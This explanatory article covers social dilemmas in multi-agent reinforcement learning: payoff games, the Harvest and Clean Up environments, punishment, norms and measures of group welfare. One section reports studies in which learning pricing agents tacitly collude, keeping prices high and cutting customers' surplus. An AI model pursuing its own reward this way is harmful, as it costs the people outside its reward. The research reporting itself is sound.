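# Can learning agents develop norms that benefit the whole group? Punishment, cooperation and welfare in multi-agent reinforcement learning

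## What is the conflict between individual reward and group welfare?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent usually has its own reward. The behaviour that brings one agent the most reward can leave the group with less, and if every agent behaves that way, each may end up worse off than if none had. Economists and game theorists studied this problem in people long before anyone built learning agents, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

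In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many thousands or millions of repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one run of the environment from start to finish. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1.

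With several agents, the environment becomes a Markov game. At each step all agents act at once, their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the difficulty of the whole field to replacing a single action with a list of actions and a single reward with a list of rewards. This leaves no single number to maximise. In a game like chess, the players' rewards add up to a constant, so the group cannot increase its total reward. In a general-sum game the total can vary, so players can gain or lose together. A self-interested agent in such a game learns only from its own reward.

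### Two games on paper

The smallest example of the conflict is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

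Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Learning agents can therefore arrive at mutual defection even though they often don't observe each other's rewards.

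A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, since a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 2 by defecting. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement that raises the total reward from 2 to 6, but both players would have to switch together.

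A rise in the total need not be a Pareto improvement. If only one of two defectors starts to cooperate, the total goes up from 2 to 5 while the one who switched falls from 1 to 0. (How to judge a group's welfare when its members' rewards differ is a separate problem.)

For larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. Each of $n$ players holds one unit and may put any part of it, $c_i$, into a common fund. The fund multiplies every contribution by $r$ and pays the result out in equal shares to all $n$ players, whether they contributed or not. Player $i$ ends up with

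$$1 - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

The dilemma exists when $r$ lies between 1 and $n$. Above 1, every contribution enlarges the total. Below $n$, the giver gets back less than it gave. Take $n = 5$ and $r = 3$: a contributed unit returns 0.6 to the giver and 3 to the group. The giver loses 0.4 and the group gains 2. For a player who either keeps the whole unit or contributes it, the payoffs are:

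| Other players who contribute | Payoff for keeping | Payoff for contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Keeping gives a player 0.4 more in every row, so the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes and everyone has 1. If all five contributed, everyone would have 3. Two contributors are enough for a Pareto improvement over nobody contributing, since they get 1.2 each and the three free-riders get 2.2 each. But either contributor would get more by withdrawing (1.6), which would leave the other with only 0.6, so the other would withdraw too. People in laboratory versions of the game behave roughly like this over time. Milinski (2026), in *Economic Games*, reports that many published experiments began with some cooperation, but it collapsed and free-riding took over after several rounds.

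### From payoff tables to environments

In a payoff table, a player cooperates by picking a row. A fishing fleet cooperates by how much it catches, where and when, over years, with only a rough idea of what the other boats are doing. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, carried the dilemma over to Markov games to capture this. Their definition starts from two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Let policies from these sets play each other and record the expected returns: $R$ for each player if both cooperate, $P$ for each if both defect, $S$ for a cooperator whose partner defects, and $T$ for that partner. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, four conditions hold:

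1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and of cooperating alone.
4. $T > R$ (greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma above, with $T = 5$, $R = 3$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$, meets all of them and has both greed and fear. Two other classic games each have only one of these motives. Chicken ($T = 4$, $R = 3$, $S = 1$, $P = 0$) has only greed, because an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. The Stag Hunt ($R = 4$, $T = 3$, $P = 1$, $S = 0$) has only fear, because an agent has no reason to defect unless it doubts that the other will cooperate.

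*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different definition, which requires every switch to cooperation to raise the group's total. The four inequalities alone do not guarantee this.

Researchers have to estimate $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ when a game unfolds over a thousand steps on a map, because the rules don't specify them. The dilemma is therefore "not assumed but measured", as Garrido-Merchán puts it. Leibo and colleagues did this first for Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples worth 1 each and can temporarily remove each other from play with two hits of a beam. A hit earns no reward. They took peaceful policies from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from environments with scarce apples and long removals. Then they matched the policies against each other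 and averaged the returns. Most settings that produced a dilemma produced a prisoner's dilemma. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Wolfpack produced all three classic games, depending on the settings.

Time and space complicate the dilemma, even though the result can still be reduced to a table of four numbers. Cooperation becomes a matter of degree, so researchers have to decide how often an agent may fire its beam before its policy counts as defection. Agents also act on partial information, and can react to what another agent is only starting to do.

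Most importantly, learning agents must learn how to cooperate or defect while they are learning whether to, and either cooperation or defection may be much harder to learn than the other. When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, defection rose in the game Gathering but fell in Wolfpack. They explain that the difficult skill in Gathering is aiming at a moving rival, which agents need in order to defect, while the difficult skill in Wolfpack is hunting together, which they need in order to cooperate. Both games contain a prisoner's dilemma, but no change to its four payoffs would account for the difference.

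The 2017 definition covers two players. Each additional player adds a dimension to the payoff table, which soon becomes unmanageable. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the table with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. The public goods table above gives the same information in numbers. The paper's conditions are similar to the earlier ones. Agents must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, and a cooperator must earn more when all cooperate than when defectors exploit it. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. In the five-player public goods game, defecting earns 0.4 more however many others cooperate, so both motives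 are present.

Researchers still use this definition. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) state the same conditions in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine fast test environments, and use Schelling diagrams to check that the environments are dilemmas.

### Harvest and Clean Up

Hughes and colleagues sort many-player dilemmas into two kinds, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the same division. In a commons dilemma, an individual gains by depleting a shared resource, while in a public goods dilemma, an individual must give up some of its own reward to provide one. Each kind has a standard test game, and much of the experimental literature uses these two games.

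In Harvest, agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and apples regrow faster when more uncollected ones remain nearby. If agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode.

In Clean Up, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up there. Cleaning the river earns no reward, and the agents who stayed in the field can eat the apples that it makes grow.

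The numbers vary between versions. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, which has five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps, an apple regrows at a given spot with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples remain within two squares, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains and zero if none do. A nearly empty patch therefore recovers at a tenth of the full rate. In their version of Clean Up, apples stop growing when waste covers 40% of the river, and every episode starts in that state, so no agent earns anything until at least one cleans. Willis and colleagues use seven agents and episodes of 2,000 steps.

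*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Harvest as the "commons game", explains why agents in it have little reason to hold back. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, while the slower regrowth that results harms everyone. As long as the agent loses less from slower regrowth than it gains from one more apple, it does better to keep picking. An agent that holds back alone loses the apple and still suffers from the others' overharvesting. The incentives are the same as in a public goods game. Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving apples unpicked, whereas in Clean Up they have to go and clean the river.

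### What punishment and norms can change

Both games usually include peer punishment, in which one agent lowers another's reward and usually loses some of its own. In Perolat and colleagues' version, a beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps. The target misses the apples it would have picked, and the shooter loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a hit instead subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Each hit therefore removes as much reward as 51 apples provide, and the group gains only if better behaviour afterwards more than makes up for that loss. Studies can therefore measure three different things: how often agents cooperate, how much reward they collect before punishment losses are subtracted, and how much remains afterwards.

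A norm is a shared pattern in which a group punishes some behaviour and leaves other behaviour alone. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, define this precisely enough to compute. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is within range of its beam. Firing the beam counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. A norm then works as a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Norms defined this way need not be good, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that real ones may discriminate unfairly, keep an inefficient economy in place, or enforce "silly rules" that neither help nor harm directly.

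When norms help, they do so in one or both of two ways. One is by changing the payoffs. Suppose every defector in the prisoner's dilemma above is fined 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2.5 instead of 5, and mutual defection yields −1.5 each. Cooperating yields more than defecting whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation becomes the new equilibrium.

The other use of a norm is to select one of several stable outcomes. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents earn 2 and 1 if both choose the first of two options, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Both ways of agreeing are Nash equilibria, so neither needs punishment to sustain it, but the agents must settle on the same one. In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses at random, picking its preferred option two thirds of the time. They then choose differently five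 times in nine and earn an average of two thirds each, less than either would get from the agreement it likes least. If both know a norm for which option to choose, they don't have to guess. A similar problem can arise in Clean Up, where a group that has accepted the need for cleaning must still work out who goes to the river.

The two jobs overlap, because punishment can itself create a second stable outcome. In the five-player public goods game described earlier, a player gains 0.4 by keeping their unit. Now each contributor also fines each free-rider 0.2, ignoring the contributor's cost of fining. If three or four of the other players contribute, a free-rider's fines total 0.6 or 0.8, so contributing is better. If none or one does, the fines total at most 0.2, so keeping the unit is better. If two do, both choices give the same payoff. Universal contribution is now a Nash equilibrium,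 but so is universal free-riding. If agents switch to whichever choice gives them the higher payoff, a group that starts with four contributors ends with five, and a group that starts with one ends with none.

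## How is a group's welfare measured when its members have different rewards?

In a group of four agents, most changes in behaviour raise some agents' returns and lower others'. Researchers therefore need a rule for judging how well the group does from its members' returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function.

The most common measure is total reward, $\sum_i R_i$. Each unit of reward counts the same whoever gets it, so the total can rise while one member loses badly. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this objection with kidney donation. Maximizing the total might require a healthy person to give a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains a life and the donor loses less than that.

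A rule at the other extreme measures welfare only by the return of the worst-off agent, $\min_i R_i$. Gains to other agents do not raise it, however large.

The Nash product, $\prod_i R_i$, multiplies the returns together. It comes from John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950. Equal percentages count equally, so doubling one agent's return exactly makes up for halving another's. Maximising the product amounts to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which, as Xu and colleagues note, engineers first used as a goal for sharing out capacity in telecommunication networks. (Some researchers train agents on such an objective. Here it only serves to score the result.)

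### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed motives, and scored their Harvest agents on four. For $N$ agents and an episode of $T$ steps, these are efficiency $U$, equality $E$, sustainability $S$ and peace $P$:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R_i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_{i} R_i},$$

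$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t_i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I_{i,t}\right]}{T}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes, $t_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ collects a reward, and $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The paper describes efficiency as an average over players, which would mean dividing the total by the number of players, $N$, but its formula divides by the number of steps, $T$. Suppose twelve agents collect 1,200 apples in 1,000 steps. The average per player is 100, while the formula gives 1.2, the number of apples the whole group collects per step. Both measures rank outcomes in the same order when $N$ and $T$ are fixed, but the rankings can differ when the group grows. If six more agents join and the eighteen collect 1,500 apples in the same 1,000 steps, the formula's result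 rises to 1.5 while the average per player falls to 83.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It is 1 if all agents have the same return and $1/N$ if one agent has everything. It doesn't measure how large the returns are, so four agents with one apple each get the same score as four agents with a hundred each.

Sustainability is the average time step at which rewards are collected. In a 1,000-step episode, a group that collects apples evenly throughout scores about 500, and a group that strips the map in the first 200 steps scores about 100. A group that picked only three apples, all in the last 100 steps, would score above 900, so a high score doesn't mean that the group collected many apples.

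Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. If twelve agents land 96 hits in 1,000 steps, and each hit removes its target for 25 steps, the group loses 2,400 of its 12,000 agent-steps and peace is 9.6 out of 12. The formula counts only time-outs, so it would not register hits in the version of the game by Hughes and colleagues, where a hit reduces reward instead of removing the target from play. Peace would stay at its maximum there however often the agents fired.

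These numbers can move in opposite directions. Late in the training runs of Perolat and colleagues, efficiency and sustainability recovered while peace declined, because fighting put agents in time-out, where they were not picking apples, and the trees had time to regrow. The efficiency curve alone would not have shown that the agents were fighting.

### A worked comparison

In a game of Clean Up, four agents might take turns cleaning the river and each earn a reward of 10. If one agent instead does nearly all the cleaning, it might earn 2 while the other three earn 14 each.

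| | Shared cleaning (10, 10, 10, 10) | One cleaner (14, 14, 14, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Total reward** | 40 | 44 |
| **Worst-off agent** | 10 | 2 |
| **Nash product** | 10,000 | 5,488 |
| **Equality** | 1 | 0.80 |

Having one cleaner improves only the total. The product falls because the other three members each gain 40%, which multiplies it by $1.4^3 = 2.744$, but the cleaner loses 80%, which multiplies it by 0.2. In the equality formula, the cleaner's reward differs from each of the other three by 12. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it equals 72, and dividing by $2 \times 4 \times 44 = 352$ gives a Gini coefficient of 0.20.

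Now suppose the designer had set the fourth agent's rewards ten times higher. This gives that agent no reason to act differently, since multiplying all its rewards by ten leaves its options in the same order. The agents do exactly what they did before, but the scores change:

| | Shared cleaning (10, 10, 10, 100) | One cleaner (14, 14, 14, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Total reward** | 130 | 62 |
| **Worst-off agent** | 10 | 14 |
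| **Nash product** | 100,000 | 54,880 |
| **Equality** | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Shared cleaning now has a much higher total, while having a single cleaner gives a higher minimum and equality score. All three of these rankings have reversed. The ranking by product is unchanged because the factor of ten multiplies both products.

Adding up rewards assumes that one unit of reward means the same for every agent. In Harvest and Clean Up this is a reasonable convention, since the agents are alike and each receives a reward of 1 per apple. The assumption is doubtful when agents have different jobs or tastes and the designer has set a separate reward scale for each, because the total then depends partly on the scales chosen. A study that reports only total reward in such a game should at least explain why the scales are comparable.

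One weakness of the product is that its ranking of outcomes can depend on where zero lies on each agent's reward scale. If the fourth agent in the original example gets a flat bonus of 10 in both outcomes, the products become 20,000 and 32,928, so the product now favors the outcome with a single cleaner. The totals, now 50 and 54, keep their order. Nash's own rule avoids this problem by multiplying the agents' gains over a fallback $d_i$, the return each would get if cooperation failed: $\prod_i (R_i - d_i)$. A flat bonus raises the return and the fallback equally, so it cancels out. Garrido-Merchán observes that designers have to specify this fallback but usually leave it implicit.

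Xu and colleagues instead subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get in the game, since logarithms require positive numbers. This choice also affects the ranking. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lowest payoff is 0. When one player exploits the other, the product of their payoffs is $5 \times 0 = 0$, which is worse than the $1 \times 1 = 1$ of mutual defection, even though the total payoff is 5 rather than 2.

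Ignoring the scale of rewards is also not always an advantage. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents dividing a pie, where one agent's utility equals its share and the other's equals the square root of its share. The Nash product is highest when the square-root agent gets only a third of the pie, because each increase in that agent's share adds less to its utility than the one before.

### Which payments count

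Whichever rule a study uses, the result also depends on what counts toward the returns, including whether fines do. For example, four agents pick 14 apples each, and one hits another with a fining beam that subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Total reward is 56 if only the apples count. If both losses count too, the returns are 13, 14, 14 and −36, and the total is 5.

Negative returns also distort the other measures. Equality, which lies between $1/N$ and 1 when no return is negative, is −6.55 for this group. The Nash product is −91,728, and it would become positive if a second agent's return also fell below zero.

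In Perolat and colleagues' version of Harvest, total reward already reflects the losses from punishment, because agents' returns exclude the apples they miss during a time-out. There is no need to subtract those losses separately. In a version with fines, total reward may or may not reflect the losses from punishment, so comparing the two versions without checking would be a mistake.

A fine of 50 and the reward of 1 for an apple are both only training signals, so a study that counts the apples has no good reason to leave out the fines. The total before fines is still useful for showing whether punishment changed what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether they gained more from the change than they lost in fines.

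Pseudorewards are different because they don't come from the environment. Suppose a designer adds the partner's reward to each agent's own in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then gets an internal reward of 6 after mutual cooperation, 5 if one exploits the other and 2 after mutual defection, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. The internal rewards after mutual cooperation add up to 12, but the environment still gives a total of only 6. Garrido-Merchán considers such a change a legitimate engineering decision if the designer reports it as a change to the problem.

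If pseudorewards counted as welfare, a designer could make a group better off by giving every agent a constant bonus, without changing what anyone does. The case for counting them is stronger when a pseudoreward represents something that matters in itself, as a person's dislike of unfairness might. A study that counts them should still report the environment's rewards separately.

If someone outside the group pays a bounty, a study that counts only the players' returns includes the gain but not the spending. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) subtract an outside institution's spending from the players' total payoff. In their model, 50 players play the prisoner's dilemma with one another and tend to copy those who earn more. The institution can spend $\theta/a$ to raise a cooperator's payoff by $\theta$, or $\theta/b$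 to lower a defector's payoff by $\theta$, where $a$ and $b$ measure how efficiently it rewards and punishes.

When $a = b$, rewards and fines of the same size produced the same amount of cooperation but different welfare. At $a = 1$, a reward costs the institution exactly what the cooperator gains. A fine costs both the defector and the institution. Rewards produced positive welfare over a much wider range of settings than fines, which did so only when the institution was highly efficient ($b$ above 2).

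### Why the rate of cooperation is no measure of welfare

Many studies report how often agents cooperate, but this doesn't measure how well the group does. In Clean Up, if every agent cleaned the river all the time, the rate of cooperation would be 100% and nobody would eat an apple.

Punishment can leave a group with more cooperators but a lower total payoff. Han and colleagues also studied peer punishment, with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. A cooperator who punishes a defector loses another 1, which leaves it with −2. If the fine is 3, the defector gets −1, so the pair's total is −3, compared with 0 for two defectors. With a fine of 5, the total would be −5.

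Across the whole population, peer punishment usually produced more cooperation than peer reward, but usually less welfare. Making fines larger relative to their cost usually lowered welfare further. Cooperation and welfare also conflicted in the institutional version. With $b = 3$, welfare peaked at a fine of about 1.6, when only about 80% of players cooperated. Heavier fines would have increased cooperation but lowered welfare.

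Two of the model's assumptions favour reward over punishment. A peer reward takes 1 unit from the giver and gives 3 to the recipient, a net gain of 2. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random, so new defectors keep appearing and punishers keep giving up payoff to punish them. If the threat of punishment alone deterred defection, these losses could be much smaller. Still, the model shows that cooperation and welfare can move in opposite directions, and researchers have been slow to check for this. According to *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), which analyses the institutional case mathematically, existing models of outside incentives largely overlook welfare.

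### Who belongs to the group?

Subtracting the cost of a bounty from the group's welfare counts whoever pays it as a member of the group. Studies usually count only the learning agents as members, but the agents' behaviour can also affect others, most clearly when pricing algorithms set what customers pay.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simulated sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each seller used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation and updates an entry whenever the seller takes that action in that situation. A seller chose among 15 prices, remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round, and received its own profit as its reward. The sellers could not communicate and were not programmed to collude.

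From the sellers' side this is a social dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other and both earn less if both do it. Making a unit costs 1. The competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, is about 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.925. Calvano and colleagues scored the outcome by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

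where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. Across the learning settings they tried, two sellers achieved a gain of 70% to 90%. In the setting they examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

By the sellers' total reward, then, the agents learned to cooperate rather well. The customers do not appear in the score, but the model's demand formula also determines what they lose. For demand of this kind, the standard measure of customers' surplus, meaning what their purchases are worth to them beyond the price, is

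$$\mu \ln\left(\sum_j e^{(a_j - p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}\right).$$

Here $p_j$ is the price of product $j$, $a_j = 2$ its quality, $a_0 = 0$ the value of buying nothing, and $\mu = 0.25$ a measure of how different the products are. The middle row of the table uses 1.78, the most common price when the two sellers settled on the same one.

| Price | Sellers' joint profit | Customers' surplus | Sum |
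|---|---|---|---|
| **1.473 (competitive)** | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| **1.78 (learned)** | 0.646 | 0.440 | 1.086 |
| **1.925 (monopoly)** | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

Compared with competition, the learned price raises the two sellers' profit by 45% and lowers their customers' surplus by 38%. Of the 0.275 that customers lose, 0.200 goes to the sellers and 0.075 is lost altogether because some customers stop buying. The learned price therefore improves the group's welfare only if the group excludes the customers. Adding everyone's welfare together still hides most of the customers' loss, because the sellers' gain offsets much of it and the total falls by only 6%.

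Researchers dispute whether the sellers enforce these prices by punishing each other. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to their earlier prices, mostly within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers with no memory, which cannot punish, made only modest gains. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine collusion, sustained by punishment.

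Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same high prices and the same response to a price cut. But forcing a seller to *raise* its price set off much the same price war. A single price cut was not profitable, but the best possible plan for each seller against its partner's fixed strategy would have increased profits by 17.5% on average. The sellers never tried such a plan. Prices also fell most of the way back to the competitive level when the researchers stopped the learning and paired each seller with a stranger. This is good evidence that the sellers had settled into a habit specific to the pair, and that punishment was not what kept prices up, at least against a rival able to plan.

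It makes no difference to customers whether threats keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing methods can also produce high prices, without any threats. The distinction matters more to a regulator. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion in law requires an agreement, so high prices from algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful, and a test for punishment can miss them.

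Not every learning algorithm arrives at high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough showed no collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues matched seven standard learning algorithms in every possible pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

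In the same kind of market, sellers built from language models kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full record of recent prices and set a new price every round. They moved towards competition when they worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a spread of prices. Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical sellers, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms differ in their models, prompts and information.

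There is also some evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. The 2020 working paper reported that adoption raised profit margins by 9% at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

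## What happens when each agent learns only from its own reward?

The simplest way to train several self-interested agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and they affect its learning only because that environment changes as they learn too. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) applied Q-learning to repeated play of that game when most research dealt with single agents or with games without mixed motives.

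Two decades later, Leibo and colleagues replaced Q-learning's table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action from what the agent sees. They trained agents for 40 million steps under different conditions in Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other by firing a beam. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

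Patient agents, which discounted later rewards less, were more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because aiming at a rival takes time now and brings extra apples only later. But if apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even patient agents didn't learn to attack.

### The Harvest experiment

Perolat and colleagues used twelve agents instead of two. Each agent in their version of Harvest was a separate DQN that learned only from the apples it picked. An apple regrew in an empty spot with probability 0.1 per step if more than four apples remained within two squares, 0.05 if three or four did, 0.01 if one or two did, and zero if none did. An apple therefore took about 10 steps to return in a full patch and about 100 steps when only one apple was left nearby. The beam removed its target for 25 steps.

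Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity:

| | Naivety (to about episode 900) | Tragedy (about 900 to 1,500) | Maturity (from about 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Close to the highest level it ever reaches | Falls to less than half of where it started | Recovers to slightly above its original level |
| **Sustainability** | Declines steadily | Drops sharply | Recovers to slightly above its original level |
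| **Peace** | Rises as agents stop firing | High until fighting breaks out | Declines steadily |

(Their account of the phases leaves out the fourth measure, equality, which they examined in separate experiments.)

At first the agents moved at random and picked apples when they happened to walk onto them, which left enough apples for the patches to keep regrowing. The agents then learned to head for the densest patches. They soon stopped firing the beam because they found no benefit in it.

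By about episode 900, the agents had become so good at harvesting that they were depleting the apples. Every agent picked as fast as it could, and at the worst point nothing was left to regrow by about step 500 of each episode. The group then collected less than half as many apples as it had when everyone moved at random.

The recovery began when agents discovered that, with few apples left, they could remove a rival by firing at it and take the apples it would have picked. They then gradually learned to fire when apples were more plentiful too. With fewer agents picking at any one time, the patches could regrow.

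Even in the "maturity" phase, after thousands of episodes of learning, the agents together collected only slightly more than they had when they moved at random.

### Conflict with a useful side effect

The beam helped the group because an agent that was hit was absent for 25 steps, and its absence helped whether or not it behaved any better when it returned. These results don't show that the agents had a norm against overharvesting. Under such a norm, an agent that takes the last apple in a patch would be more likely to be hit than one that leaves it. In Harvest, the agents fired to get rid of competitors, and an agent that spares the last apple is still a competitor, so being hit gives an agent little reason to hold back.

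Later papers describe the recovery differently. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes it to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) write that agents come to harvest more sustainably, balancing immediate reward against preserving the resource.

A control run supports the first description. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, groups were far less sustainable and often ran out of apples before an episode ended. If the agents had only learned restraint, they should have kept the apples from running out without the beam. But this doesn't rule out restraint, because an agent that can keep others away has more reason to leave apples for later.

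Two other experiments support that last point. In the first, an agent played alone on a small map where random play sometimes stripped every apple, and it learned a nearly optimal policy that kept the apples growing. An agent can therefore learn restraint with this algorithm, at least when no other agent can take the apples it leaves.

In the second, twelve agents played together but only one could use the beam. That agent learned to guard a territory. It moved over a smaller part of the map than the others, generally kept a healthy stock of apples there, and collected more per episode. It showed restraint only with these apples, which it had effectively made its own. The other eleven agents generally depleted the rest of the map.

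### Who gains from exclusion?

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and varied how easy it was to defend a territory. They built maps with walled regions that had one entrance or several, and a map with no walls. Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could more easily keep others out.

To see whether an early lead lasted, the researchers tracked the most successful agent of the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. On maps with no walls or with several entrances per region, that agent had no lasting advantage. When each region had one entrance, the first agent to learn to exclude others took most of the reward for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. When one of the single-entrance regions was also richer in apples, the others never caught up. The agents all had the same abilities, so the inequality came from which agent learned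 first and what the map allowed it to defend.

The experiments also suggest that self-interested agents fight more than is good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that use the beam with policies that don't, in groups with different mixtures of the two. After 3,000 episodes of training, agents with the beam earned more than those without it in every mixture, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But the average return was highest when seven agents didn't use the beam.

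### Newer algorithms and more games

Many recent studies use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts an agent's policy directly in small steps instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. Guo and colleagues used it to measure what self-interest costs a group in a wider range of games. They trained agents in the nine SocialJax environments, once on each agent's individual reward and once on a common reward, where every agent receives the group's total. These are the average returns:

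| Game | How an agent cooperates | Individual reward | Common reward | Individual as share of common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | Leaves the other player's coins alone | 39 | 164 | 24% |
| **Harvest, open map** | Leaves apples to regrow | 67 | 420 | 16% |
| **Harvest, one entrance per room** | Leaves apples to regrow | 71 | 338 | 21% |
| **Harvest, two entrances per room** | Leaves apples to regrow | 69 | 342 | 20% |
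| **Clean Up** | Cleans the river | 0 | 970 | 0% |
| **Coop Mining** | Mines gold with others, not iron alone | 446 | 726 | 61% |
| **Mushrooms** | Eats mushrooms that reward others | 232 | 398 | 58% |
| **Gift Refinement** | Gives away tokens, which triples them | 105 | 505 | 21% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena** | Collects "cooperate" tokens | 144 | 227 | 63% |

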